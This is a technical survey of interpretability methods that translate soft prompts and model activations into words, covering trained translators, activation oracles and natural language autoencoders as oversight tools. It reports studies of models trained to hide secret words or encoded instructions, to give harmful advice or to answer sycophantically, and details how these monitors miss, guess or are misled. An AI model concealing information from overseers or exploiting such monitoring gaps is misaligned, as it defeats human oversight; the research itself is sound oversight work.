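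The overseer could instead find a good pair of layers on known tasks and reuse it. Kongsomjit and colleagues tried this on a large set of synthetic classification tasks, and InSPEcT didn't recover a single correct label. For a soft prompt that distinguished musical instruments, the readout was about identifying an author as Shakespeare or Marlowe. The decoder had apparently copied this from the carrier prompt, where it was one of the example tasks written by Ramati and colleagues. When Kongsomjit and colleagues searched all the pairs on the five datasets from the original InSPEcT study, the method found every label on three of them. The failure on the synthetic tasks is therefore stronger evidence about reusing one pair of layers than about the limits of patching.

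### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues replaced the search with training. Their translator, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an adapter, takes the vectors of a soft prompt as input and learns to describe the task. Training it requires many soft prompts with known tasks, and each soft prompt needs its own dataset.

Kongsomjit and colleagues made 5,500 synthetic datasets. They used a language model to generate five related labels for each dataset, such as music, films, books, art and software, and 100 sentences for each label. They then trained a soft prompt of twenty vectors on each dataset, and trained the translator to turn those vectors into the list of labels. They trained a second translator on a more varied set of 539 tasks from an existing collection, including summarising text and writing questions, with the collection's written instructions as the target text. They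 held back some tasks from both sets for testing.

On the held-out synthetic tasks, the translator had a recall of 0.80, so it named 80% of the correct labels on average. Its F1, which also penalises wrong labels, was 0.68. InSPEcT scored 0 on both. For the musical instruments, the translator listed all five correct labels (piano, violin, guitar, flute and drum) but also harp, cello and banjo, which someone without the answer key would have no reason to doubt. Its recall here was 1 and its F1 was 0.77.

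Results on the general tasks were weaker. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, was 0.24 between the translations and the real instructions, compared with 0.14 for InSPEcT. Some translations were almost exactly right, while others were completely wrong. For the soft prompt that sorted film reviews into five grades, the general translator described a task of sorting sentences into invitations, calls to retweet, and information. Another soft prompt separated subjective from objective sentences about films. Its translation named both labels correctly but described the texts as Amazon food reviews. Kongsomjit and colleagues counted this as a success because they only checked for the labels.

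The translator is at least practical. Training it took about three days, including the time to train all the soft prompts, and translating a new soft prompt then requires no search over layers. But the translator probably works only for soft prompts made for the same base model, so each base model would need its own translator.

### Using the translation as a prompt

A readout could resemble the official instruction through a lucky guess about a common kind of task. Kongsomjit and colleagues therefore replaced the soft prompt with its translation, gave the model no other instruction, and measured how well it did the task. The translations averaged 0.22, compared with about 0.70 for the soft prompts, so they kept roughly 32% of the performance. InSPEcT's readouts kept 13%.

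On the training tasks, the real instructions scored only about 0.24 when used as prompts, so even a perfect description of the task might keep only about a third of the soft prompt's performance. The rest may come from something that an instruction doesn't convey well, such as the exact form of the expected answers. The 32% is therefore not the share of the soft prompt that the translation captured. Comparisons with other prompts are more informative. 84% of the translations did at least as well as a generic request to predict the output, compared with 47% for InSPEcT, and 25% of the translations did at least as well as the real instruction.

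Part of the translator's score may also come from selection, because for each task Kongsomjit and colleagues sampled ten translations and kept the one that worked best on the training examples. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports an experiment that controlled for this kind of problem, using soft prompts that help a model find objects in specialised pictures, such as aerial photographs. With the soft prompt in place, the model described the objects in the training images and then condensed its descriptions into one written instruction. The researchers also ran the same procedure without the soft prompt, and counted only the difference between the two scores as the soft prompt's contribution. Kongsomjit and colleagues did not run the equivalent control, which would be to pick the best of ten translations of *unrelated* soft prompts.

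Text can also work as a prompt and still mislead a person. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new word vectors, each to produce a certain style of answer. They then asked the otherwise unchanged model what each word meant, and tested its replies by using them in place of the vector. On average, the vectors moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way to the training examples, and the longer descriptions moved it 83% of the way. One vector, trained to produce single-sentence answers, had "lack" among its synonyms. Few people would guess that "lack" meant "brief", but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the word also shortened a Gemini model's replies. A high score in this test shows that a text has the right effect on a model, but a person still has to check that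 the text means what it appears to mean.

### A soft prompt that learned a shortcut

A deeper problem with the translator is that nobody knows the true description of what a soft prompt has learned, so Kongsomjit and colleagues labeled each soft prompt with the description of the task it was meant to learn. They acknowledge that the translator therefore learns to describe the task and not how the soft prompt solves it.

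Suppose the accounting firm trains a soft prompt to sort client emails into "urgent" and "routine". The training emails come from the weeks before an audit, and nearly all the urgent ones contain the word "audit", while hardly any of the routine ones do. The soft prompt could learn to make the model classify emails by that word alone. The model would then sort other emails from the same weeks correctly almost every time.

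The general translator would probably write something like "Classify the email as urgent or routine based on its content." Some soft prompts in its training set must have picked up shortcuts too, but their target text was still the official instruction. If two soft prompts for the same task use different rules, the translator gets the lowest loss by giving both the same description. Training thus teaches it to ignore the difference that the firm needs to know about. The readout correctly describes the intended task, but it is a false state claim if the firm takes it to describe the rule in the vectors.

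Some of the published results fit this worry. One soft prompt, meant to distinguish pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow, was right only 41% of the time, yet the translator listed all five labels perfectly. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that the vectors may contain the right instructions and that the model is too small to carry them out. Alternatively, the translator may have recognised the general subject and filled in the usual words.

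Using the translation as a prompt wouldn't expose the shortcut either. The plain instruction would do somewhat worse than the soft prompt on the firm's emails, as translations usually do. To detect the shortcut, the firm would need emails for which the two rules give different answers. For example, the soft prompt would mark "The audit is finished and you don't need to do anything" as urgent, though it is routine, and "Payroll is down and wages are due tonight" as routine, though it is urgent. A model with the written instruction should get both right. Average scores don't show which emails the two prompts disagree on, so the firm should compare the answers email by email and look for what the disagreements have in common.

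Patching might help identify which shortcut to test, because it doesn't train the decoder on official descriptions. Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Certain words in SNLI are known shortcuts because they occur far more often with one answer than with the others. When the carrier prompt asked which features the task used, these words appeared more often in the readouts than they had before training. If a readout contained such a word, the model also tended to overuse the matching answer. But Ramati and colleagues already had a list of suspicious words to count, whereas the firm would have to notice "audit" in a readout without knowing that it mattered. If "audit" didn't appear, that wouldn't rule out the shortcut.

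### Choosing a description by its fit to the data

Hu, Koyejo and Potts go further in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (September 2026), selecting descriptions by how well they explain the training data. They tested the method on data with a hidden influence. For example, they told a model that it loved cats and had it continue thousands of number sequences. The numbers seem unrelated to cats, but training another model on them can pass on the preference. A soft prompt trained on the same data can learn this preference as well as the apparent task of continuing a sequence.

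Their method, SALVE, trains a soft prompt of 128 vectors on the numbers and then asks the same model to repeat its instructions. The model often replies with a generic phrase about being a helpful assistant, so SALVE builds the description one sentence at a time. It samples many possible next sentences, uses each partial description as a written prompt, and keeps the four under which the model best predicts the training data. There is a mathematical reason to expect this to work. If *s*\* is the instruction that produced the data, the expected loss under any other instruction *s* is

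L(s) = constant + E[KL(p(· | x, s\*) ‖ p(· | x, s))],

where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. No other text can fit better than the original instruction.

The description named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When used as prompts, the descriptions made the model name that animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original instruction and 5% for the model's default prompt. In another method, GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts after seeing examples of the data and the scores of earlier attempts. For the cat data, it described a "strict numeric puzzle solver", which is probably close to what a translator trained on official task descriptions would write.

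SALVE could plausibly also catch the email shortcut. A rule about the word "audit" would predict the firm's labels better than a general instruction, so the search would rank it higher. But SALVE needs the training data, and an overseer who receives only the vectors may not have it. The model also has to propose the right sentence before SALVE can choose it. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) had the same problem with activations in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. Single-word methods may return "black" when the concept is "black hole", so their system has the model propose longer phrases and scores each one against the original activation. The system ranked the right phrase in the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases when they added that phrase to the candidates, but in only 23% to 62% when the model had to propose it.

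The best-fitting text may also leave out the hidden influence. SALVE was much less reliable when Hu and colleagues gave the first model its preference by altering its activations instead of using a written instruction. In about a third of those runs, the search found a description that named the animal but selected a different description. Other descriptions contained invented material. In one, from a test with data that encouraged flattery, the speaker promised only to compliment the user, then warned that it was "very judgmental about carbs". An overseer with the training data could remove one sentence at a time and remeasure the fit to see whether the remark about carbs contributed anything.

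## Training a model to answer questions about activations

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained their translator on soft prompts whose tasks they already knew. Researchers can train a decoder for activations the same way if they know in advance what some activations should encode. They can arrange this by giving the target model an instruction and then asking the decoder about the instruction's effects. The experiments below all used activations from a running model, not stored memory tokens.

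### Questions with known answers

LatentQA is the task of answering free-form questions about activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced it in *LatentQA* (2024; revised version at ICLR 2026). Most requests, such as "What color is the sky?", don't make a model do anything worth asking about, so Pan and colleagues put a controlling instruction before each one. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the instructions, dialogues, questions and answers. The dataset has 16,732 examples: 4,670 with a goal for the model to pursue, 3,359 with a persona to adopt, and 8,703 with information to use.

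In one of the paper's examples, the instruction is "Imagine you are a pirate", the request is "What color is the sky?", and the reply is "It be blue, matey". The question for the decoder is "How will the assistant speak?", and the correct answer is "Like a pirate".

The target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first processes the instruction and the request. The system copies the layer-15 activations at the request's six tokens. None of these tokens refers to pirates, but attention has carried information from the instruction into their activations. The decoder is a copy of the target model with an adapter. The system inserts the six vectors at layer 0, where the decoder's processing begins, into placeholders before the question. Pan and colleagues chose layers 15 and 0 by trial. They suggest middle layers hold the most information about meaning, and inserting the vectors at layer 0 gives the decoder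 the most steps to process them.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss on the answer,

loss = −Σ log P(a_t | V, q, a_<t),

where V stands for the six vectors, q for the question and a_t for the token at position t of the answer. Suppose the decoder gives "Like" a probability of 0.5, "a" 0.8 and "pirate" only 0.01. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 4.61 = 5.52, and most of it comes from "pirate". Training adjusts the adapter so that these vectors make "pirate" more likely. If that probability rises to 0.6, the loss falls to 1.43. The target model itself doesn't change.

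In some examples, the decoder also receives the activations at the instruction's tokens. Pan and colleagues withhold them in others because the decoder could otherwise learn to copy the word "pirate" from them.

The correct answer comes from the instruction, and nobody checks that the six vectors encode that answer. If the target model ignored the instruction, or if layer 15 no longer encoded it, training would still reward "Like a pirate", and the decoder would learn to guess. Pan and colleagues tried to make the replies follow the instructions more closely, partly by having a stronger model write the replies. They still warn that the decoder may hallucinate, because there is no ground truth for what an activation encodes.

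The main test was nevertheless a good check on whether the decoder was guessing. It had the target model play a famous person or a fictional character, and gave the decoder only the activations from the user's messages. These messages were the same for every persona, so any information about the persona had to come from the activations. On a list of 25 scientists, the decoder was 18.7 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4, which read the whole conversation, including the model's replies. It beat SelfIE, the untrained patching method, by 77.3 points. When the target model played Claude Shannon, its replies hinted at codebreaking, which would have fitted Alan Turing equally well, but the decoder could tell the two apart.

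### From LatentQA to activation oracles

In the persona test, the answer was a name that the target model had just read. An overseer would also like to find out things that are not in the input, such as a habit the model picked up in training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested in *Activation Oracles* whether a broader training mixture would make this possible. They trained decoders, which they called activation oracles, on a million examples of three kinds.

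| Training task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the model's instructions (data from LatentQA) | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |
| Classifying text, from seven existing datasets | 336,000 | Is this statement true? |
| Recovering nearby words | 600,000 | Can you predict the previous 7 tokens that came before this? |

Training the oracle to recover nearby words requires no human labels or written answers, because any text supplies both the activations and the correct response. For the refund note, the oracle might receive the activation at "audit" and have to produce the preceding words, "asked us not to phone before the". In half of the examples, it predicts the words that come next instead. The words it predicts never overlap with the tokens that supplied the activations, so it can't just convert each vector back into its own token.

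Karvonen and colleagues took activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the target model, and stated the layer number in the oracle's prompt. Instead of overwriting the placeholders, they added each vector to the activation already there:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

Here h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, v is the vector from the target model, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. Vectors from different layers therefore have similar lengths when they are added, but any information in the length of v is lost. Karvonen and colleagues insert the vectors at layer 1. When they tried overwriting h at that layer instead of adding to it, the activations grew about 100,000-fold during training.

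The trained oracles also worked on layers a third and two thirds of the way up, which were not used in training, but did much worse on the lowest layers. An oracle would probably need new training to read memory tokens like NextMem's, which come from the top layer of a specially adapted encoder.

### Secret words and harmful advice

Karvonen and colleagues' hardest tests used models that withheld information. In the Taboo test, twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The researchers asked each model for its word and, after it refused, passed its activations to the oracle with the question "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle, which had been trained only on the original Gemma, named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

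In another test, Llama-3.3-70B received an encoded instruction that it had learned to follow without revealing. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The researchers did better with a simpler attack. They wrote the beginning of a confession, such as "The secret is", and let the model finish it. But oracles beat this kind of attack on Taboo and on a test about the user's gender.

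The test for harmful tendencies used six models that had learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Karvonen and colleagues gave each model and its original version a harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They subtracted one set of activations from the other, leaving a difference that reflected the extra training. The oracle described this difference ten times, and an auditing agent tried to infer from the descriptions what the model had learned. The agent's reports scored about 2 out of 5 on average, the same as with an existing method that needs tuning for each task.

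A score of 2 means the report identified the topic, such as finance, but didn't identify the advice as harmful. Karvonen and colleagues argue that higher scores may not have been possible, because only one of the six models misbehaved noticeably outside its topic. The oracle helped to identify what a model had been trained on, which an auditor could use to decide where to look, but the results don't show that an oracle can recognise a harmful model.

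More varied training data improved the results. Karvonen and colleagues compared training mixtures in twelve combinations of model and test, and the full mixture scored highest in ten. Adding a dataset also adds examples, so they ran another comparison with the total fixed at 400,000. Replacing 60% of the question-and-answer data with the nearby-words task still improved most scores. Increasing the total from 400,000 to a million examples helped further.

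Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the model under suspicion can backfire. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, and then trained an oracle on each version. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on the suspect model. (These models had trained only on Taboo, and some of the activations came from hints, which helps explain why the scores are much higher than Karvonen and colleagues' 21%.) The word was still detectable inside the oracle that had stopped reporting it. The oracle probably learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training and never helped the oracle choose between answers.

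### Trouble on safety tasks

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, March 2026) tested the released oracles on ordinary reasoning models with no planted secrets, and found that 49.4% of the answers were too general to be useful. For example, when asked what the target model was uncertain about, the oracle often answered that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which could apply to almost any maths problem.

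The specific answers were often wrong. When the target model was solving a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by two hens. The BANANA answer also concerns arrangements, so the oracle may have detected the type of problem and made up the details.

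The oracles also did badly on tasks they could not solve by text inversion, which means recovering nearby words and reasoning from them. Given activations from just before the target model answered an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept predicting 10 or 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369. Another task was to detect sycophancy, defined here as a model changing its answer to suit the user. The oracle's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sycophantic case above a random ordinary one, was 0.60 at best, where 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but Jakkli and colleagues tested it on its training data, which inflates its score.

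The oracles were better at detecting small artificial changes. When Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" vector to the target model's activations, the oracle detected it before the text sounded any different. They suggest that training a model to keep a secret may similarly add nearly the same vector to all its activations. This would explain why the oracles did well on Taboo and badly here, and would make the Taboo score a poor guide to how well they detect secrets that a model acquires in other ways. The later conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, calls the results "a meaningful negative update" on the released oracles as general safety tools, but describes the problems as fixable.

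### An attempt at repair

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the oracles' flaws. Karvonen and Nanda are co-authors, so the paper comes from people involved in both the original work and the criticism.

Their most effective change was to replace the LatentQA data. They argue that many of its questions ask for details of a long prompt that the activations may not contain, which teaches the oracle to guess. For the new data, a language model takes a chain of thought written by the target model, splits it in two, and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. The other changes were to

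- supply activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one,
- use text written by the target model, instead of web pages, for the nearby-words task, and
- double the strength of the inserted vectors.

Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of eleven tests. Some are tasks with definite answers, such as finding a Taboo word, predicting a number, or predicting whether the target model is about to change its mind. In others, a language model judges whether an answer is specific and free of invented details. On a scale where 0 is chance, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310.

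The new questions at first led to more invented details, which Bauer and colleagues attributed to the oracle making more specific claims. As they added the other changes, the score for avoiding such errors rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for specific answers improved greatly, from 0.076 to 0.205, but was still low.

Bauer and colleagues describe their oracles as substantially easier to use but only marginally more capable. The AObench average combines ease of use and capability, so it can nearly double even if the oracle can't extract much more from an activation. Oracles they trained for particular tasks matched simple classifiers but never clearly beat them. The improved oracles still hallucinate often.

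They also argue that some of the earlier failures came from how people tested the oracles. The original oracle tends to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, so its accuracy on their sycophancy task was 0.50, but comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave an AUC of 0.83. This doesn't fully explain the results of Jakkli and colleagues, who also used AUC and got a much lower figure, though on a different model and with only twenty prompts. The original oracle also did better with more activations when asked to explain why the target model was about to change its mind, scoring 1.26 out of 5 from the last activation alone and 2.10 from the last fifty.

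*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) uses an oracle that receives activations from every layer of the target model, each inserted at the corresponding layer of the oracle.

### How a question can supply its own answer

Even a well-trained oracle's answers depend on how the question is worded. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simply rewording questions changed their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. In one test, the oracle had to explain why a model had deliberately given a poor answer. The question could leave the reason open ("Why did the assistant answer with this?") or suggest one ("Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?"). The researchers trained these oracles on LatentQA's data without the classification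 tasks, which may have made them more sensitive to wording.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, found a much larger effect. The target model, Qwen3-8B, had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. It usually recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Jo took sixteen such cases and gave the oracle the activations at the words of the recommendation itself, so this should have been easy. Only the question varied:

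| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| What answer is this model going to give? | 2 of 16 |
| What is the model recommending? | 7 of 16 |
| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 of 16 |

The activations encoded the recommendation in all three rows, even when the oracle gave a wrong or empty answer to the open question. But the question that worked best limits the oracle to two answers, and it gives one of them even when the activations are unrelated to both. Jo asked the same question about activations from unrelated prompts, including recipes and philosophy, and the oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 usable cases. An answer of "drive" is therefore weak evidence about the target model, while "walk" is fairly strong evidence.

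The training loss helps explain this. An oracle with a low loss gives each answer roughly the probability it had in the training data given the vectors and the question, P(a | V, q). If the vectors contain nothing relevant, this reduces to P(a | q), and the oracle favors answers that usually go with such a question. Questions written about a known instruction add to the problem because they tend to ask about things that are really there, so the oracle gets little training in rejecting false premises. When Jakkli and colleagues asked whether the model solving the ice cube puzzle was missing any information, the oracle replied that the number of fish caught on the first day was missing.

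Suppose a supervisor wants to know why the accounts agent hasn't phoned the client, and asks an oracle, "Is the agent waiting for the audit to finish?" If the oracle replies, "Yes, the agent is waiting until the audit is over," it could have taken every important word from the question without using the activations. If the supervisor asks, "Why hasn't the agent phoned?" and the oracle mentions the audit, that is better evidence, because the word had to come from the activations or from a lucky guess. The supervisor could also ask the leading question about activations from an unrelated task, as Jo did. If the oracle gives the same answer, its first reply is very weak evidence.

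Researchers already correct for one bias in two-option questions, an oracle's preference for whichever option comes last. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or deployment", then asking again with the words swapped and averaging the results. This doesn't correct for a preference for a particular word, such as "drive", which only a comparison with unrelated activations would reveal.

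Open questions avoid suggesting an answer, but the supervisor still has to think to ask about the phone call. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of activation oracles, which don't reveal what nobody thinks to ask about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a similar problem with a model that unexpectedly replied in Russian to a user writing in English. An unprompted description of its activations showed that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker, and the researchers doubt that anyone would have thought of the right question beforehand.

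## Describing an activation so that it can be rebuilt from the words

Researchers can train an activation oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, doesn't need such answers. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the higher the description scores. Anthropic explains that the design is indirect because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. The distance between two vectors is easy to measure, and any text can supply activations to train on.

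Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026 and trained NLAs for three Claude models and several open ones. Their experiments and the others below used activations from a running model, not stored memory tokens.

### From vector to words and back

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, and the activation replaces one token's embedding in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The system rescales the activation before inserting it, and in the open models this makes its length well above that of an ordinary embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that rescaling helps the vector pass intact through the early layers to layers that can interpret it. They didn't study the mechanism closely, but found that the choice of scale makes a real difference.

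The reconstructor reads the description inside another fixed prompt. It needs only the layers up to the one the activation came from, so it is smaller than the verbalizer. *NLA Models*, kitft's public collection of trained NLAs, lists a 27-billion-parameter verbalizer and a 19-billion-parameter reconstructor for layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B. The system takes the reconstructor's activation at the last token of its prompt. That vector comes from reading a *description* of, say, the refund note, while the original came from reading the note itself. Šekrst and Geld explain that the two vectors therefore lie in different regions of the same space, and that a learned conversion (multiply by a matrix, then add a fixed vector) maps the first to the second.

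Training tries to minimise the reconstruction loss,

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between them. The system first scales every activation to length one. An NLA therefore learns only the direction of an activation and, as *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) notes, discards its magnitude.

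A loss of 0.24 means little by itself, because it could be good or bad depending on how much the activations differ from one another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time.

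Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands. The refund note gives (1, 0) and a recipe gives (0, 1), so the average is (0.5, 0.5). Guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 in both cases. Now suppose the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the note and (0.6, 0.8) for the recipe. The squared errors are 0.08 and 0.40, which average 0.24, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.5 = 0.52. This figure combines a good reconstruction of the note with a poor one of the recipe. Judging a particular description requires the error for that activation, which the system can compute as long as it still has the vector.

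### A warm start on guesses

Training on the round trip from the start doesn't work well, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation from a later layer in place of a word, and it writes nonsense. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE went up. This can happen because the reconstructor can learn to use strings that mean nothing to a person.

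They therefore added a warm start, in which both models first learn from written examples. The researchers cut texts off at random points, took the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. One text about arrests at a Korean royal court broke off mid-title at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary mentioned the formal historical chronicle style, the upcoming cabinet meeting, and the need to finish the word "Joseon". The verbalizer learned to write such summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start usually brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

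Claude saw the text but never the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what a model might represent at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They used mostly ordinary documents instead of conversations, partly to avoid having Claude guess at an AI assistant's thoughts. An NLA therefore starts from these written guesses, but later training can move it away from them.

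How far it moves depends on what is wrong with the guesses. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes tests on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one, every summary in the warm start ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add it to every description, but dropped it within the first 12% of the reinforcement learning that followed. In another, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city. Descriptions in these tests had a limit of 150 tokens, and a remark that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor. But when an NLA started from deliberately false summaries of the text, nearly all of its claims were still false at the end of training. Its FVE was 0.68, against 0.70 for an NLA with an ordinary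 start, so the FVE is almost no help in detecting such a start.

### Training on the round trip

After the warm start, the two models train together. At each step, the verbalizer describes a batch of activations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild them from the descriptions. Both models then learn from the result, but in different ways.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. It takes the description as input, and each training step adjusts its weights to bring the rebuilt vector a little closer to the original activation.

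The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a series of separate word choices. No small adjustment turns "refund" into "invoice", so the system can't pass the error back through the text. Instead, it gives each whole description a reward equal to minus the squared error. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training compares their rewards. Suppose four descriptions of an activation from the refund note lead to errors of 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. The average is 0.30, so training makes the last description more likely and the first one less likely. Training doesn't identify which words made the difference, so if the last description contained a false detail as well as a useful one, it would reinforce both.

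Nothing in this reward requires readable English, or any connection between what the words mean and what the activation encodes. A penalty holds the verbalizer near its starting style:

objective = average reward − β × KL(verbalizer now ‖ verbalizer after the warm start).

Here the KL distance is between the two versions' predictions of the next word, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The verbalizer can depart from the style of Claude's summaries only if reconstruction improves enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty protects that style but does not measure whether the summaries are true.

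The finished Claude NLAs had an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes more steps than the last. For example, if going from 100 steps to 1,000 added 0.2, adding another 0.2 would take until step 10,000.

For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The warm start took additional compute. ceselder's independent NLA for another model of similar size, *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, began reinforcement learning at an FVE of 0.53 and levelled off at about 0.78 after 800 steps. A university group could manage this much compute, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the compute needed may be prohibitive for the largest models.

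Developers may not have to train a new NLA for each new version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained for one model also works on lightly retrained versions of it, with little loss of FVE. If the accounting firm fine-tuned an open model on its own files, it could probably use an existing NLA for that model. But a small drop in average FVE would not show whether the NLA can describe what the firm's training added.

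### Chalnev's independent version

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method, described in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023. Chalnev trained on activations from the middle of Qwen3-8B. The warm start used about 50,000 examples of the kind used to train activation oracles, without any summaries by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then ran for 4,000 steps, with four descriptions of each activation.

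The rebuilt activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction. That is still a large error. For vectors of length one, the squared error is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, which gives about 0.40, the same as for the badly rebuilt recipe in the example above. The descriptions were nevertheless distinct enough to tell most of the activations apart. When Chalnev described and rebuilt each of 1,000 activations, the closest original was the right one 95.7% of the time. Chalnev considers this a check that the round trip works, not a sign that the descriptions are good.

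The descriptions leave out information that simple classifiers, trained directly on the activations, can recover. The classifiers were more accurate on all six yes-or-no tasks, including sentiment (88.5% against 72.5%) and the language of the text (99.5% against 50.7%, which is close to chance). Training on text in several languages raised the descriptions' accuracy on the language task to 78.5%. For arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, the descriptions never gave the right answer, although a classifier could identify its first digit from the same activations every time.

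### What changes during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether descriptions become more informative as the FVE rises, using five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should encode. In one test, a transcript contains about thirty multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked. The marked options are either all right or all wrong, and the test is whether the description correctly reports which.

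Scores improved over training for all three Claude models, though some of the gains were small. On the classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, so most of what this test measures was already present after the warm start. The researchers suggest that the missing information may not be in the chosen activation, that the test may be noisy, or that some information may be hard for even a perfect verbalizer to put into words.

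The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout, yet it scored highest on four of the five tests. The target models differ in too many ways to draw much from this, but it shows that NLAs of different models can't be ranked by FVE alone. A language model that simply read the input would probably do well on all five tests. The tests can therefore show that one NLA is more informative than another, or that an NLA is improving, but not that an NLA is needed.

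Writing quality fell steadily over the same period, which is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on good prose. Descriptions keep the layout of Claude's summaries but become more crowded and less grammatical. One from the small Qwen2.5-7B model, about a fitness article that broke off inside the word "exercise", included "exerise combination to achieve a upper body exer-cise pattern" as a possible continuation. The reward formula may be partly responsible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had applied a logarithm to the error to limit the effect of a few extreme values, but the scaling to length one later made this unnecessary. In informal tests, removing the logarithm slowed training but gave much better writing at the same FVE.

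Training on the round trip also helped the verbalizer with other tasks. When the researchers retrained it to answer questions, it made a better activation oracle than a plain copy of Opus 4.6 did. However, the version that had only been through the warm start sometimes beat versions with more training, and the simpler task of recovering nearby words often worked as well and used fewer resources.

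### More layers and more positions

A standard NLA reads one activation, from one layer and one position, so it misses anything the target model holds elsewhere. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to broaden what an NLA reads in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Their baseline was an NLA for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, trained for 500 steps. On six of the Taboo models, this NLA revealed the secret word more reliably when it received an activation from an earlier layer, even though it had trained only on layer 24.

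Their *multilayer* version gives the verbalizer 28 activations from the same position, one for each layer from 8 to 35. The reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24, because rebuilding more layers brought no clear benefit. This version was better at naming those six secret words and at detecting concepts injected at layer 12. On the other tests, it did about as well as the baseline or better.

The *attention-pooling* version adds one more vector, which summarises the layer-24 activations at all earlier positions:

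z(t) = Σ w(s) · W h(s), summed over positions s before t.

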